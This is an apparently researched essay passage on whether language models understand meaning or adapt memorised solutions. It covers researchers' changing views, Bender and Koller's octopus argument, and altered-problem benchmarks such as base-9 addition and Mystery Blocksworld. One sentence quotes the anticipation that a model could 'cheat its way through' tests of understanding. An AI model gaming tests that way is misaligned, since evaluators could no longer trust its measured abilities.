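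Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician with a Fields Medal, announced a project on automatic theorem proving on 28 April 2022 (Azerbayev, 2022, *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*). In *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*, he explained why he would not use machine learning for it. He wrote that its weaknesses included tasks that involve reasoning in an essential way, learning from a few examples, and "genuine understanding" as opposed to "sophisticated mimicry". He planned instead to work out how people find proofs and program a computer to do the same, and he hoped that within a few years such programs might be useful at the level of a first-year undergraduate. Gowers allowed that there might well be progress on the weaknesses of machine learning, and later added a note that some had already happened without his knowing.

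Four years later, in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), he reported "a fairly large revision" of his view. In under two hours, and with no mathematical input from him, the model had produced what he judged a perfectly reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis in combinatorics. He recalled that mathematicians had at first laughed off claims that models had solved problems, because many of the "solutions" were answers the model had found in the literature, but that they had since become less dismissive.

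Gowers changed his mind much less about how the models do mathematics. Apparently clever arguments often turn out to have precedents, so in May 2026 he thought it still just possible to believe that the models merely put existing knowledge together. He added that quite a lot of good human mathematics does the same. By August OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems, one of which he had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) suggests that the models combine very wide knowledge with the speed to try a great many unpromising ideas. He doesn't yet see in them a "nose", a mathematician's sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere. When he discusses open problems with ChatGPT, it often reports having reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounds promising at first, but less so after five reductions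 without obvious progress.

This view partly resembles the retrieval claim, because it attributes much of the models' success to known techniques. But Gowers doesn't say that the models fail when no similar problem has a known solution, and he thinks it likely that they will acquire the missing sense quite soon. Unlike most participants in the dispute, he also says what would convince him: a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method utterly different from anything he had thought of trying.

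Other mathematicians describe smaller steps. In 2024, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, compared the AI models of the day to "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" research assistants. The Decoder contrasts this remark with his much more positive recent comments. By March 2026, according to AI Beat (2026), he was calling his AI-assisted way of working "almost mundane". ChatGPT had supplied an argument using a classical theorem that he had not known, and he fitted it into a proof whose overall plan was his own. Finding the right old theorem is useful, and it is also what the retrieval claim predicts a model can do. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, likewise reported that the systems were still mostly rehashing techniques from the literature.

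Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in September 2025 that GPT-5 had helped him with a proof. Its early attempt was wrong, but he explained how he knew, and after a few rounds it gave him something better (quoted in Willison, 2025). He compared the process to working with a graduate student, but said GPT-5 almost certainly couldn't yet write the whole paper. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto made a much stronger claim after a February 2026 challenge in which AI models solved over half of ten research-level questions. He wrote that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer" (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026).

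Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan gives a less dramatic account than some other researchers. Pixton (2026) says that language models mainly help him write code and find papers, two tasks that never took much of his time. He thinks that some of his exchanges with them began to improve his understanding of mathematics on balance only in 2026, and that the effect is still relatively small.

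### Those who held their position

LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, accepts that language models have many of the abilities that impressed the people above. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech fair in Paris he called the models useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding. But in a May 2025 interview, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that merely scaling them up would never produce human-level AI. He repeated in the New York Times in January 2026 that they are no path to it, adding "I have said that from the beginning", and the French magazine Alliancy reported the same view from him in September 2026. Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026) summarises his reasons, which are that the models can't predict the consequences of their actions, can't plan, and can't model the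 messy physical world.

He has kept to the same conclusion, but at least one of his examples failed. In January 2022 he said that no language model would ever learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because this is so obvious that nobody writes it down. By 2023 chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move. His defenders can reply that people had by then discussed the example widely online, so the models may have memorised the answer. That may explain this one answer, but it does not support the claim that text could never teach such things.

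Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and oversees its Gemini models, shares LeCun's expectation that something else is needed. He said at Davos in January 2026 that today's systems are "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Neither man's forecast depends on the claim that the models only repeat their training data.

Emily Bender, the linguist who wrote the stochastic-parrots paper with Timnit Gebru and others, argues that language models don't understand meaning, and new capabilities have not changed her mind. In March 2025 she debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had claimed, as lead author of a 2023 paper, to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. According to Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she argued that a chatbot's output makes sense only because its readers make sense of it, and that feeding text in and getting text out tests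 only how closely the system models its training data. Bubeck agreed that benchmarks don't show understanding, but thought that probing a system in conversation could. Bender has since kept to her view. *Media*, her list of her articles and interviews, includes a February 2026 interview with El País whose headline quotes her and her co-author Alex Hanna as saying that people who read AI-written text think there is a mind behind it, when there are only numbers.

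An afternoon like Potts's would not change her mind, but stronger evidence might. She says the claim that the models understand is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence, and the data needed to check it must not be hidden.

Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen has a more methodological complaint. She told Quanta Magazine that the principle has stayed the same since 2013, when researchers began learning representations of words from large bodies of text in the hope that these would help with other tasks. In her view, only the architectures and the public mood have changed, and language is not a solved problem. She considered building another benchmark for GPT-3 but stopped seeing the point, since she would be testing a company's product for free. In a 2024 paper, she and Sasha Luccioni argued that several popular claims about large models go beyond the evidence, including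 the claim that they acquire abilities nobody trained them for. McCoy agrees that anyone who studies a system's abilities should be able to inspect its training data. This objection also applies to many of the researchers who changed their minds. Potts, for example, could not check whether his logic questions, or close variants of them, were in GPT-3's training text.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the range of their training examples. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. In 2025 he presented the success of newer systems as support for his view, because many of them use conventional programs, such as code interpreters, and he had long recommended that kind of hybrid. His argument is reasonable for those systems,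 but it doesn't explain the results of experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that July. Those models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad by reasoning in ordinary language without such tools.

Richard Sutton's statements about language models show a disagreement with his admirers more than a change of mind, though commentators often name him as a researcher who moved the other way. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods fed with more computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. Many people took language models to be the proof, but he made no promises about them in the essay. In a September 2025 interview he called them a dead end, because they imitate what people say and don't learn from the results of their own actions. He has studied learning from experience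 for decades.

Choi comes a little closer to having changed her mind. After finding GPT-3 exciting, she published work in late 2023 showing that the latest GPT models became very bad at multiplication once the numbers had three or four digits. Some colleagues reacted, she said, as if she had "hurt their baby". She found herself turning into a "negative naysayer", which she thought was a necessary role but didn't want to be her only one. But she doesn't say that she had come to think less of the models.

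### How these accounts reach the public

People with a dramatic story are more likely to tell it, and reporters are more likely to print it. A researcher whose opinion had changed slowly, or not at all, would have had less to contribute to Quanta Magazine's oral history, *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field*. Success also gets written up more often than failure. Knuth published a note because a model solved his problem, but a mathematician who tries a chatbot without success usually publishes nothing, so nobody can tell from such notes how often the models succeed.

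Researchers also had unequal access to the models. Callison-Burch and Potts's group could use GPT-3 before most people, and Gowers writes that he was fortunate to be given ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Other researchers who used weaker or free versions in the same month could reasonably have thought less of the models.

Many of the speakers also have something to gain. Tal Linzen of New York University, who also works at Google, complained to Quanta Magazine that the supposedly scientific conversation includes people with a stake in a company potentially worth $50 billion. Bowman works for Anthropic, and Bubeck was at OpenAI when he debated Bender. LeCun has founded a company to build an alternative to language models, and Bender and Marcus have written books against the hype. These interests are a reason to give more weight to results that others can check and to statements that, like Chollet's, went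 against the speaker's earlier position.

The well-known sceptics are a selected group too. Bender counted five workdays without media contact between January and June 2023. Reporters who want a sceptic tend to go back to the few they know, who by definition haven't changed their minds. A researcher who considered GPT-3 a parrot in 2021 and dropped that view in 2024 without announcing it would appear in neither group.

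## The view that language models handle form without meaning

Bender's argument about meaning does not depend on language models performing badly, so better performance alone is not evidence against it. She and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, published it in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a year before the phrase "stochastic parrot" appeared in print. Julian Michael, who led the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, writes in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) that the dispute over whether a system can learn meaning from form alone started with a blog post and a response, and grew into a long Twitter argument in 2018.

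### The argument and the octopus

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about a piece of language, such as ink on a page, the bytes of a text file or the sounds of speech. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across or bring about, and it concerns something outside language, such as a window that she would like someone to open. They define meaning as a relation between the two. If E is the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents, then

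M ⊆ E × I

M is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use it to convey. One expression can belong to many pairs. For example, "It's cold in here" may be a request to shut the window or a complaint about the landlord. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

Listeners can work out a speaker's intent because each expression also has a standing meaning, which stays the same from one occasion to the next. For "It's cold in here", the standing meaning is roughly that the temperature around the speaker is low. The listener combines this with what she knows about the speaker and the room. Bender and Koller apply their conclusion to standing meanings too. They hold that a system trained only on text can't learn what "cold" means, which is a more surprising claim than that text doesn't record what a speaker privately wanted.

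The argument is that training text contains expressions without the intents or standing meanings that go with them, and a learner cannot work out how expressions relate to either by studying expressions alone. More text would not help, because it would only add more expressions.

A toy language (not theirs) shows why this argument is persuasive and where it might fail. It has two words, "blip" and "blop", one meaning rain and the other sunshine, and each day speakers say the word for that day's weather. If rain and sunshine are equally common and come in random order, swapping the words' meanings would leave the statistics of the record the same, so no learner could tell from it which word means rain. English is much less symmetrical. Rain floods streets and sunshine doesn't, so swapping the meanings of "rain" and "sunshine" would change the statistics unless many other words changed meaning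 too.

Bender and Koller make their case with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, which can't see either island, taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

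The octopus can manage small talk. When A describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it can congratulate her because B has responded that way to similar messages. Later, when a bear attacks A, she telegraphs that she has some sticks and asks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting words to things, as well as reasoning and inventiveness. They also gave the bear message to GPT-2, whose replies would not have helped A.

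Michael writes that the claim about form and meaning has at times caused "outright confusion", and the octopus story may be partly responsible. The octopus has never had contact with coconuts or bears, and it has read only the messages between two islanders. A model trained on the web also lacks that contact, but its training data includes plenty of text about bears and sticks. Current chatbots give sensible answers to A's message, so GPT-2's failure to do so showed a weakness of GPT-2 and was poor evidence that a useful reply requires contact with the world.

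In a more controlled example, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code published on GitHub, but never shown what any program does when it runs. They say that it could not work out a program's output, because nothing in the code states what the instructions do. Published code often includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs. Bender and Koller concede that a learner designed to interpret these tests would have partial grounding, meaning some link between the symbols and what they stand for.

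They also appeal to how children learn language. In one study they cite, Dutch children who watched German television on their own did not learn German. This suggests that children need to share a situation with a speaker, but it is weak evidence about machines. Language models are trained on far more language than any child hears from television, and children may learn differently.

### Where "stochastic parrot" came from

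*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot", in which "stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how the forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". This definition combines two claims, that language models recombine their training data and that they do so without reference to meaning.

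Most of the paper is about the question in its subtitle, whether language models can be too big. Bender (2025) summarises it in a lecture slide as a list of risks, beginning with environmental harm and financial cost. The paper cites an estimate that one experiment in designing and training a transformer emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. Google engineers later calculated that this estimate was far too high. The paper also cites an estimate that raising the standard machine translation score by 0.1 cost $150,000 in computing.

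Much of the rest of the paper concerns training data. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links from the discussion site Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filters can narrow the selection further. The developers of one large collection threw out every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, which would also have removed many pages written by gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document. This advice doesn't depend on the argument about meaning, so someone who thinks language models understand a great deal could still accept it.

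In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", Bender and colleagues explain why readers find a language model's text meaningful. When people talk, they rely on shared knowledge and keep guessing at each other's intentions, and they do the same when they read something by an author they have never met. Bender and colleagues say that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it, nor "any model of the world, or any model of the reader's state of mind", so its apparent coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". They give the example of GPT-3, which, after a few questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group, produced a detailed and fluent career history for the group's leader.

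Google's managers objected to the paper before it was published. Gebru, who led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, lost her job in December 2020. Google said she had resigned, but Gebru said she had been dismissed, and El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) also calls it a dismissal. In February 2021, Google dismissed Mitchell, who is listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The dispute made the paper famous well beyond its field, and many people have since used "stochastic parrot" to mean only that chatbots repeat their training data.

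### Bender's clarifications of 2026

Bender corrected that reading in a May 2026 essay, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, and in an interview with IEEE Spectrum the following month. She is the phrase's best-known defender, and she says a model's output is usually a remix of its training text rather than direct regurgitation. A search that found most chatbot sentences to be new would therefore not contradict her.

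She also says that the phrase is a description, not an empirical hypothesis. This fits an earlier remark, quoted in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, that it was a way "to make vivid" that these systems don't understand. If it is a description, no benchmark score could refute it, but it could still be inaccurate. Whether a model has communicative intents may depend on how one defines them, but the denial that it has "any model of the world" is partly a claim about what is inside the network, and researchers can look for such a model (a later section covers what they have found). They can also check whether the network works by stitching sequences together. Her defenders could reply that whatever a network computes, it derived from statistics of text. That is true of pretraining, but it would be equally true of a model that had worked out the rules of arithmetic from examples, so on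 this reading the phrase implies little about what a model can do.

"Stochastic parrot" describes only language models and was never meant to cover a chess program or a chatbot's built-in calculator. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the broader term, "artificial intelligence", doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies.

Her third clarification concedes that models trained on images and text may meet the 2020 definition of meaning in a limited way, because their training data contains more than linguistic form. She has not softened her view of the products, though. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she accuses companies of designing chatbots to seem human, for example by having them write "I".

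### Meaning as a place in a web of concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill challenge the definition of meaning that the argument starts from. They argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts. Knowing the word "grandmother", for example, includes knowing how it relates to "mother", "parent" and "old". Many terms mean something even though there is nothing to point at. No one has ever seen a perpetual motion machine, but people can explain why one wouldn't work. Because text contains a lot of information about how concepts relate, Piantadosi and Hill think that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. They add that nobody can tell whether a model does so from its training data or training method alone, because that depends on how the model's internal states relate to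 one another.

Bender and Koller's defenders can answer that a web of relations among words does not determine what the words are about. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary can follow definitions from one character to the next forever without learning which one means "horse". The "blip" and "blop" example illustrates the same point. The asymmetry of English weakens this answer but doesn't refute it. If a learner knew the world separately, the relations among English words would probably rule out nearly every wrong way of matching words to things. A model trained only on text has no such separate knowledge. The real disagreement is whether it needs any, and Bender and Koller settle this by defining meaning as a relation to intents that concern things outside language.

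In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) say it is a fallacy to treat language, meaning and understanding as if each were a single thing that a system either has or lacks. They argue that there are several kinds of understanding, that language models acquire a structural kind, and that no theoretical reason has emerged for denying that this is real understanding. A defender of Bender and Koller could accept this and reply that they specified which kind they meant. Their conclusion would then apply only to that kind, and would not support headlines saying without qualification that language models "don't understand".

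*Mapping Latent Spaces* uses the study of history to challenge the emphasis on communicative intent. It points out that historians routinely find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins, which no single author with a clear purpose produced. This shows that a text can be meaningful to readers without an intent behind it. Bender would agree, since she holds that readers supply the meaning of a chatbot's output. But the example doesn't show that whatever produced the text understood it.

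### Borrowed reference, and what true statements reveal

People often refer to things they know very little about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he meant elms, because other people in his community could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). People wrote the text that the models are trained on, and a causal history connects those people's uses of "elm" to actual trees. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that there is good reason to think a model's words can inherit this connection, even though the model has had no contact with trees.

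On the usual version of this theory, though, someone who picks up a word must intend to use it as others do. A parrot that learned to squawk "elm" from people talking about trees isn't talking about trees itself. Defenders of Bender and Koller can say that a language model also lacks this intention, so the dispute again depends on whether a model can intend anything. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, referring to something takes less than understanding it. Putnam could use "elm" to refer to elms without knowing how to recognise one.

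In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith take up the point about unit tests mathematically. They imagine a learner that can find out whether any two expressions have the same value, as it could if its text contained enough true statements of equality. They ask whether the learner can give two expressions the same representation if and only if they have the same value. It can if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. For instance, it could put all expressions in a fixed order and label each one with the first expression equal to it, so that "2 + 2", "1 + 3" and "4" would share a label. But if an expression's value can change with its context, as the value of x does in a program, there are languages for which no algorithm can succeed.

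Both sides can use this result. It proves that text can reveal more about meaning than Bender and Koller's short argument suggests, since a learner can work out from text which expressions mean the same if the language is simple enough. But natural languages are full of words such as "I" and "here" whose meaning depends on context, and even a learner with perfect labels would know only that "4" and "2 + 2" have the same meaning, not that either has anything to do with four coconuts. Real models also don't meet the proof's assumptions, because web text contains falsehoods and a model can't use it to check whether any two given expressions mean the same. On the other hand, a proof that the task is impossible for a whole class of languages doesn't rule out very good approximations in the cases people care about.

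### Pictures, ratings and working code

In 2020 nearly every large language model was trained on text alone. Many of the leading models now learn from images too, so an argument about form alone needs changes to apply to them. Bender can reasonably call their grounding thin, because a captioned photograph links the word "coconut" to a pattern of pixels but doesn't show why anybody would ask for a coconut. Still, it's hard to say why pixels should count as contact with the world and text should not, since a model receives both as numbers. If the photograph counts because a real coconut caused it, then, as Mandelkern and Linzen would point out, a castaway's written description of a coconut has a real coconut among its causes too. Images and text may differ only in how strongly they connect a model to the world.

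Post-training raises a similar problem. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) says that critics coined the phrase for models trained to predict web text, which are nothing like the systems people use today. "Nothing like" is too strong, because today's systems start from the same kind of pretraining. But a person who rates a chatbot's answers is often judging whether it did what the user wanted, so the ratings carry some information about intents, which Bender and Koller said were missing. In *🎯🦜* (2026), a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the 2021 definition, Salvaggio has most trouble with the claim that a language model's text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because a whole industry adjusts that text to suit an imagined reader. He still thinks the intent belongs to the company, not the model. Bender could add that a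 rating carries very little information, and that the example answers companies pay people to write are just more text.

She would find it harder to give that reply about code. Developers train some reasoning models by running the programs the models write and rewarding those that pass tests. By Bender and Koller's own account of unit tests, this seems to give a model partial grounding in what code means. That grounding doesn't extend to physical objects such as coconuts, but it makes it difficult to defend a blanket claim that language models have access only to form.

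### What would follow if the argument were right

Even if Bender and Koller are right that no language model trained on text has any access to meaning, it does not follow that the models copy. The octopus in their thought experiment writes messages that B never sent. Nor does copying rule out understanding, since a priest who recites a psalm from memory may understand every word. In the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues treat the release of memorised training text as a separate risk.

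It also would not follow that a model must fail any particular test. The same paper says that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", but it doesn't list these tasks, so whenever a model passes a new test, a defender of the view can say it was one of them. Bender and colleagues even anticipate a model that can "cheat its way through" tests of understanding. In places, though, they rely on test results, as when they say that BERT's failure on altered questions shows that no understanding was taking place. If failing a carefully altered test is evidence against understanding, passing one should be at least weak evidence for it.

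Some of Bender's other statements are predictions, and these have held up poorly. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the 2020 paper said that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Language models have long been able to do this. A defender might object that later models had post-training or had memorised the sum, but the original claim made no exception for memorised sums.

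She went further in a 2024 lecture at Harvey Mudd College. When a language model's output is correct, she said, "that is just by chance", and she compared using one to consulting a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers (The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*). Taken literally, this is false. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right about once in a thousand tries, whereas o1 had solved most of the problems. She may have meant that next-token prediction does not specifically reward truth, which is a fair point about pretraining but less fair about a model like o1 if its developers rewarded it for correct answers.

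## The view that models adapt memorised solutions, and tests with altered problems

According to the retrieval claim, a model that solves most of the problems on the AIME does so by adapting solutions it remembers. It could do this because solutions to more than forty years of AIME papers are online, and new problems often resemble old ones. Researchers can test the claim by changing the familiar surface of a problem while keeping its logic. A model that relies on recall should do worse on the altered problems, while a model that has learned the general method should do about as well as before.

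### The claim at its strongest

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, puts this view most bluntly. His paper *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) calls language models "n-gram models on steroids" and describes what they do as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone stored in it, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing memorised pieces with no guarantee of reproducing any of them exactly. In his view, this process produces both the models' apparent creativity and their false statements.

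He illustrates the difficulty of telling reasoning from recall with the old interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who heard it had to think, but today a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has practised on lists of interview questions. A language model has read more of those lists than any candidate could.

A real n-gram table would have no entry for most prompts, so his description depends largely on the word "approximate". He doesn't specify how approximate retrieval can become before it counts as something else.

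François Chollet bases his version of this view on a distinction he drew in 2019 between skill and intelligence. Developers can produce skill at a known task by using enough training examples, as chess programs show. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so a high score on a familiar kind of test is not evidence of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run his tests, updated the argument in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The paper describes models without reasoning training as "limited to memorization and interpolative retrieval". It says reasoning models can adapt to somewhat unfamiliar tasks, but only in subjects that their training text covers well and where a program can check the answers. On this view, reasoning models draw on practised chains of reasoning instead of the practised answers that older models used.

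The linguist R. Thomas McCoy and his colleagues proposed a graded version of this view in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They argue that a system trained to predict text will be more accurate when the task, the question and the right answer are all common in text, even if the logic of the task doesn't depend on how common they are. They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although the decoding rule was the same. They add that their view can make the models look more impressive, since it is remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode a cipher at all.

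Kambhampati's version predicts that a model will mostly fail when the surface details of a problem change. McCoy's version predicts only that the model will do worse, so a small drop in performance would support McCoy's version and count against Kambhampati's.

### The same sum in base 10 and base 9

Addition in an unusual number base is an example of an altered problem. In base 10, 46 + 37 = 83. The units add up to 6 + 7 = 13, which is one ten and three, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1. The tens add up to 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

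Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and its second column counts nines instead of tens. The units still make thirteen, but thirteen is one nine and four, so the solver writes 4 and carries 1. The second column again makes 8, and the answer is 84. (To check: in base 9, "46" means 4 × 9 + 6 = 42 and "37" means 34. They add up to 76, which is 8 × 9 + 4.)

In any base b, a solver who adds digits x and y and a carry c follows the same two rules:

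digit to write = (x + y + c) mod b

digit to carry = ⌊(x + y + c) / b⌋

where "mod b" means the remainder after dividing by b, and the brackets mean rounding down. Anyone who knows the rules needs to change only b. A system that had merely stored the answers to two-digit sums would return 83, which is wrong.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of several bases. GPT-4, the best of them, got 100% right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. When told to think step by step, it scored 98.2% and 38.6% respectively. It mostly understood base 9, since it named the next whole number correctly 90% of the time. It was also more accurate in more common bases. It scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, which programmers use, but 38.4% in base 11.

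When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base-9 addition rose to 88.4%. It could not have reached that score by reciting base-10 answers, because the two bases give the same answer for only about a quarter of two-digit sums, those in which neither column reaches nine. GPT-4 could evidently apply the rules in another base, but its unreliability without examples seems to count against the view that it had learned addition as a general procedure.

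The other tasks gave equally mixed results. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether short chess openings were legal, then swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops. Its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, barely better than chance, even though it could say where the swapped pieces stood. When they rewrote logic problems so that the premises contradicted common sense, its accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 82.7%. GPT-4 seems to have had a fairly general method for logic but almost none for chess openings. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one system.

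Reasoning models have narrowed such gaps. McCoy and colleagues repeated their own tests on OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and it did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. On shift ciphers, it ranged from 92% for the most probable hidden messages to 47% for the least probable.

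### School mathematics with new questions

Many early claims that language models could reason relied on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Later models may have trained on these problems because they were online. Scale AI therefore had people write about 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty without help from a language model. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Models that gave the text of the old problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation caused part of the drop. Even the models with the largest drops still solved many of the new problems.

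For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a team at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on these versions, but GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of the drops were small enough to be chance, and that the new versions often had larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder.

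Adding an irrelevant clause reduced accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Across the altered problems, accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the weakest model and by 17.5 for o1-preview, an early version of o1.

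We would expect this error if the retrieval claim were right, since nearly every number matters in ordinary school problems and "but five of them" usually signals a subtraction. The error could also come from a reasonable guess that the questioner mentioned the size of the kiwis for a purpose, as people usually do. The Apple team did not give the altered problems to schoolchildren, some of whom would probably subtract the five as well.

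A 2025 test called MATH-Perturb targets the retrieval claim more directly. Kaixuan Huang and colleagues made small edits to 279 hard competition problems so that the original solution method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the edited problems, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. The models sometimes applied the old method anyway. But the edited problems were often harder too, so misplaced recall does not explain the whole drop.

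### Planning problems with the names removed

Kambhampati's own evidence came from planning. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, a solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time, and it can move only a block with nothing on top. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of his group's problems. The group then wrote a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block and "succumb" for putting it down. Kambhampati reports that GPT-4's performance "plummeted precipitously", while conventional planning programs, which ignore what names mean, solved the renamed problems easily. This was probably the best evidence for the retrieval claim for models of that generation.

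The case for this view became weaker with the first reasoning models. In September 2024 Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview, and it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of model on a newer set of problems. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved 92% of the ordinary problems but only 18% of the renamed ones. QwQ-32B, a fairly small reasoning model, did well on both. It typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of working before it solved a renamed problem, far more than it needed for an ordinary one.

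In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test, which they later extended to models released in 2026. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld, delivery by truck and the warehouse puzzle Sokoban. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, compared with at most five in a widely used earlier set. They also made a version of the tasks with every name replaced by a random string, and used a program to check each plan the models produced.

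| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Every model that solved any problems did worse without meaningful names, as McCoy's version of the view predicts. But even without them, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched a program that won part of the 2023 International Planning Competition, though the model needs vastly more computing power than the program, which runs on a single processor. This result is hard to reconcile with Kambhampati's 2024 description if it is applied to current models.

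The models could still be recalling solutions if they first recognise the disguised domains. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's working and found that it regularly identified Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure alone, but never the remaining four. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost far more tasks in the domains it did not recognise. It lost seven of 104 tasks in the recognised domains and seven of 141 in the others.

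The model's working also contained something like retrieval of a general strategy. In Blocksworld, it often unstacked everything onto the table and built the target from scratch, a well-known strategy that it had probably read about. But a person who learned this strategy from a textbook and applied it correctly to hundreds of blocks would still be solving the problem, and no stored plan would fit a newly generated arrangement.

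*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) disguises Blocksworld-like problems differently, by restating them as rewriting a graph, a network of points and links. Gemini 3 Pro found plans close to the shortest possible in both forms, and the length of its working grew in proportion to the number of logical steps. It solved fewer problems in the graph form, probably because that form was not in its training data, but it sometimes solved graph problems harder than the Blocksworld equivalents.

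### How much a partial drop can show

Suppose that a share r of a model's correct answers depends on a familiar surface, and that the rest would survive any disguise. Then

accuracy on altered problems = (1 − r) × accuracy on original problems

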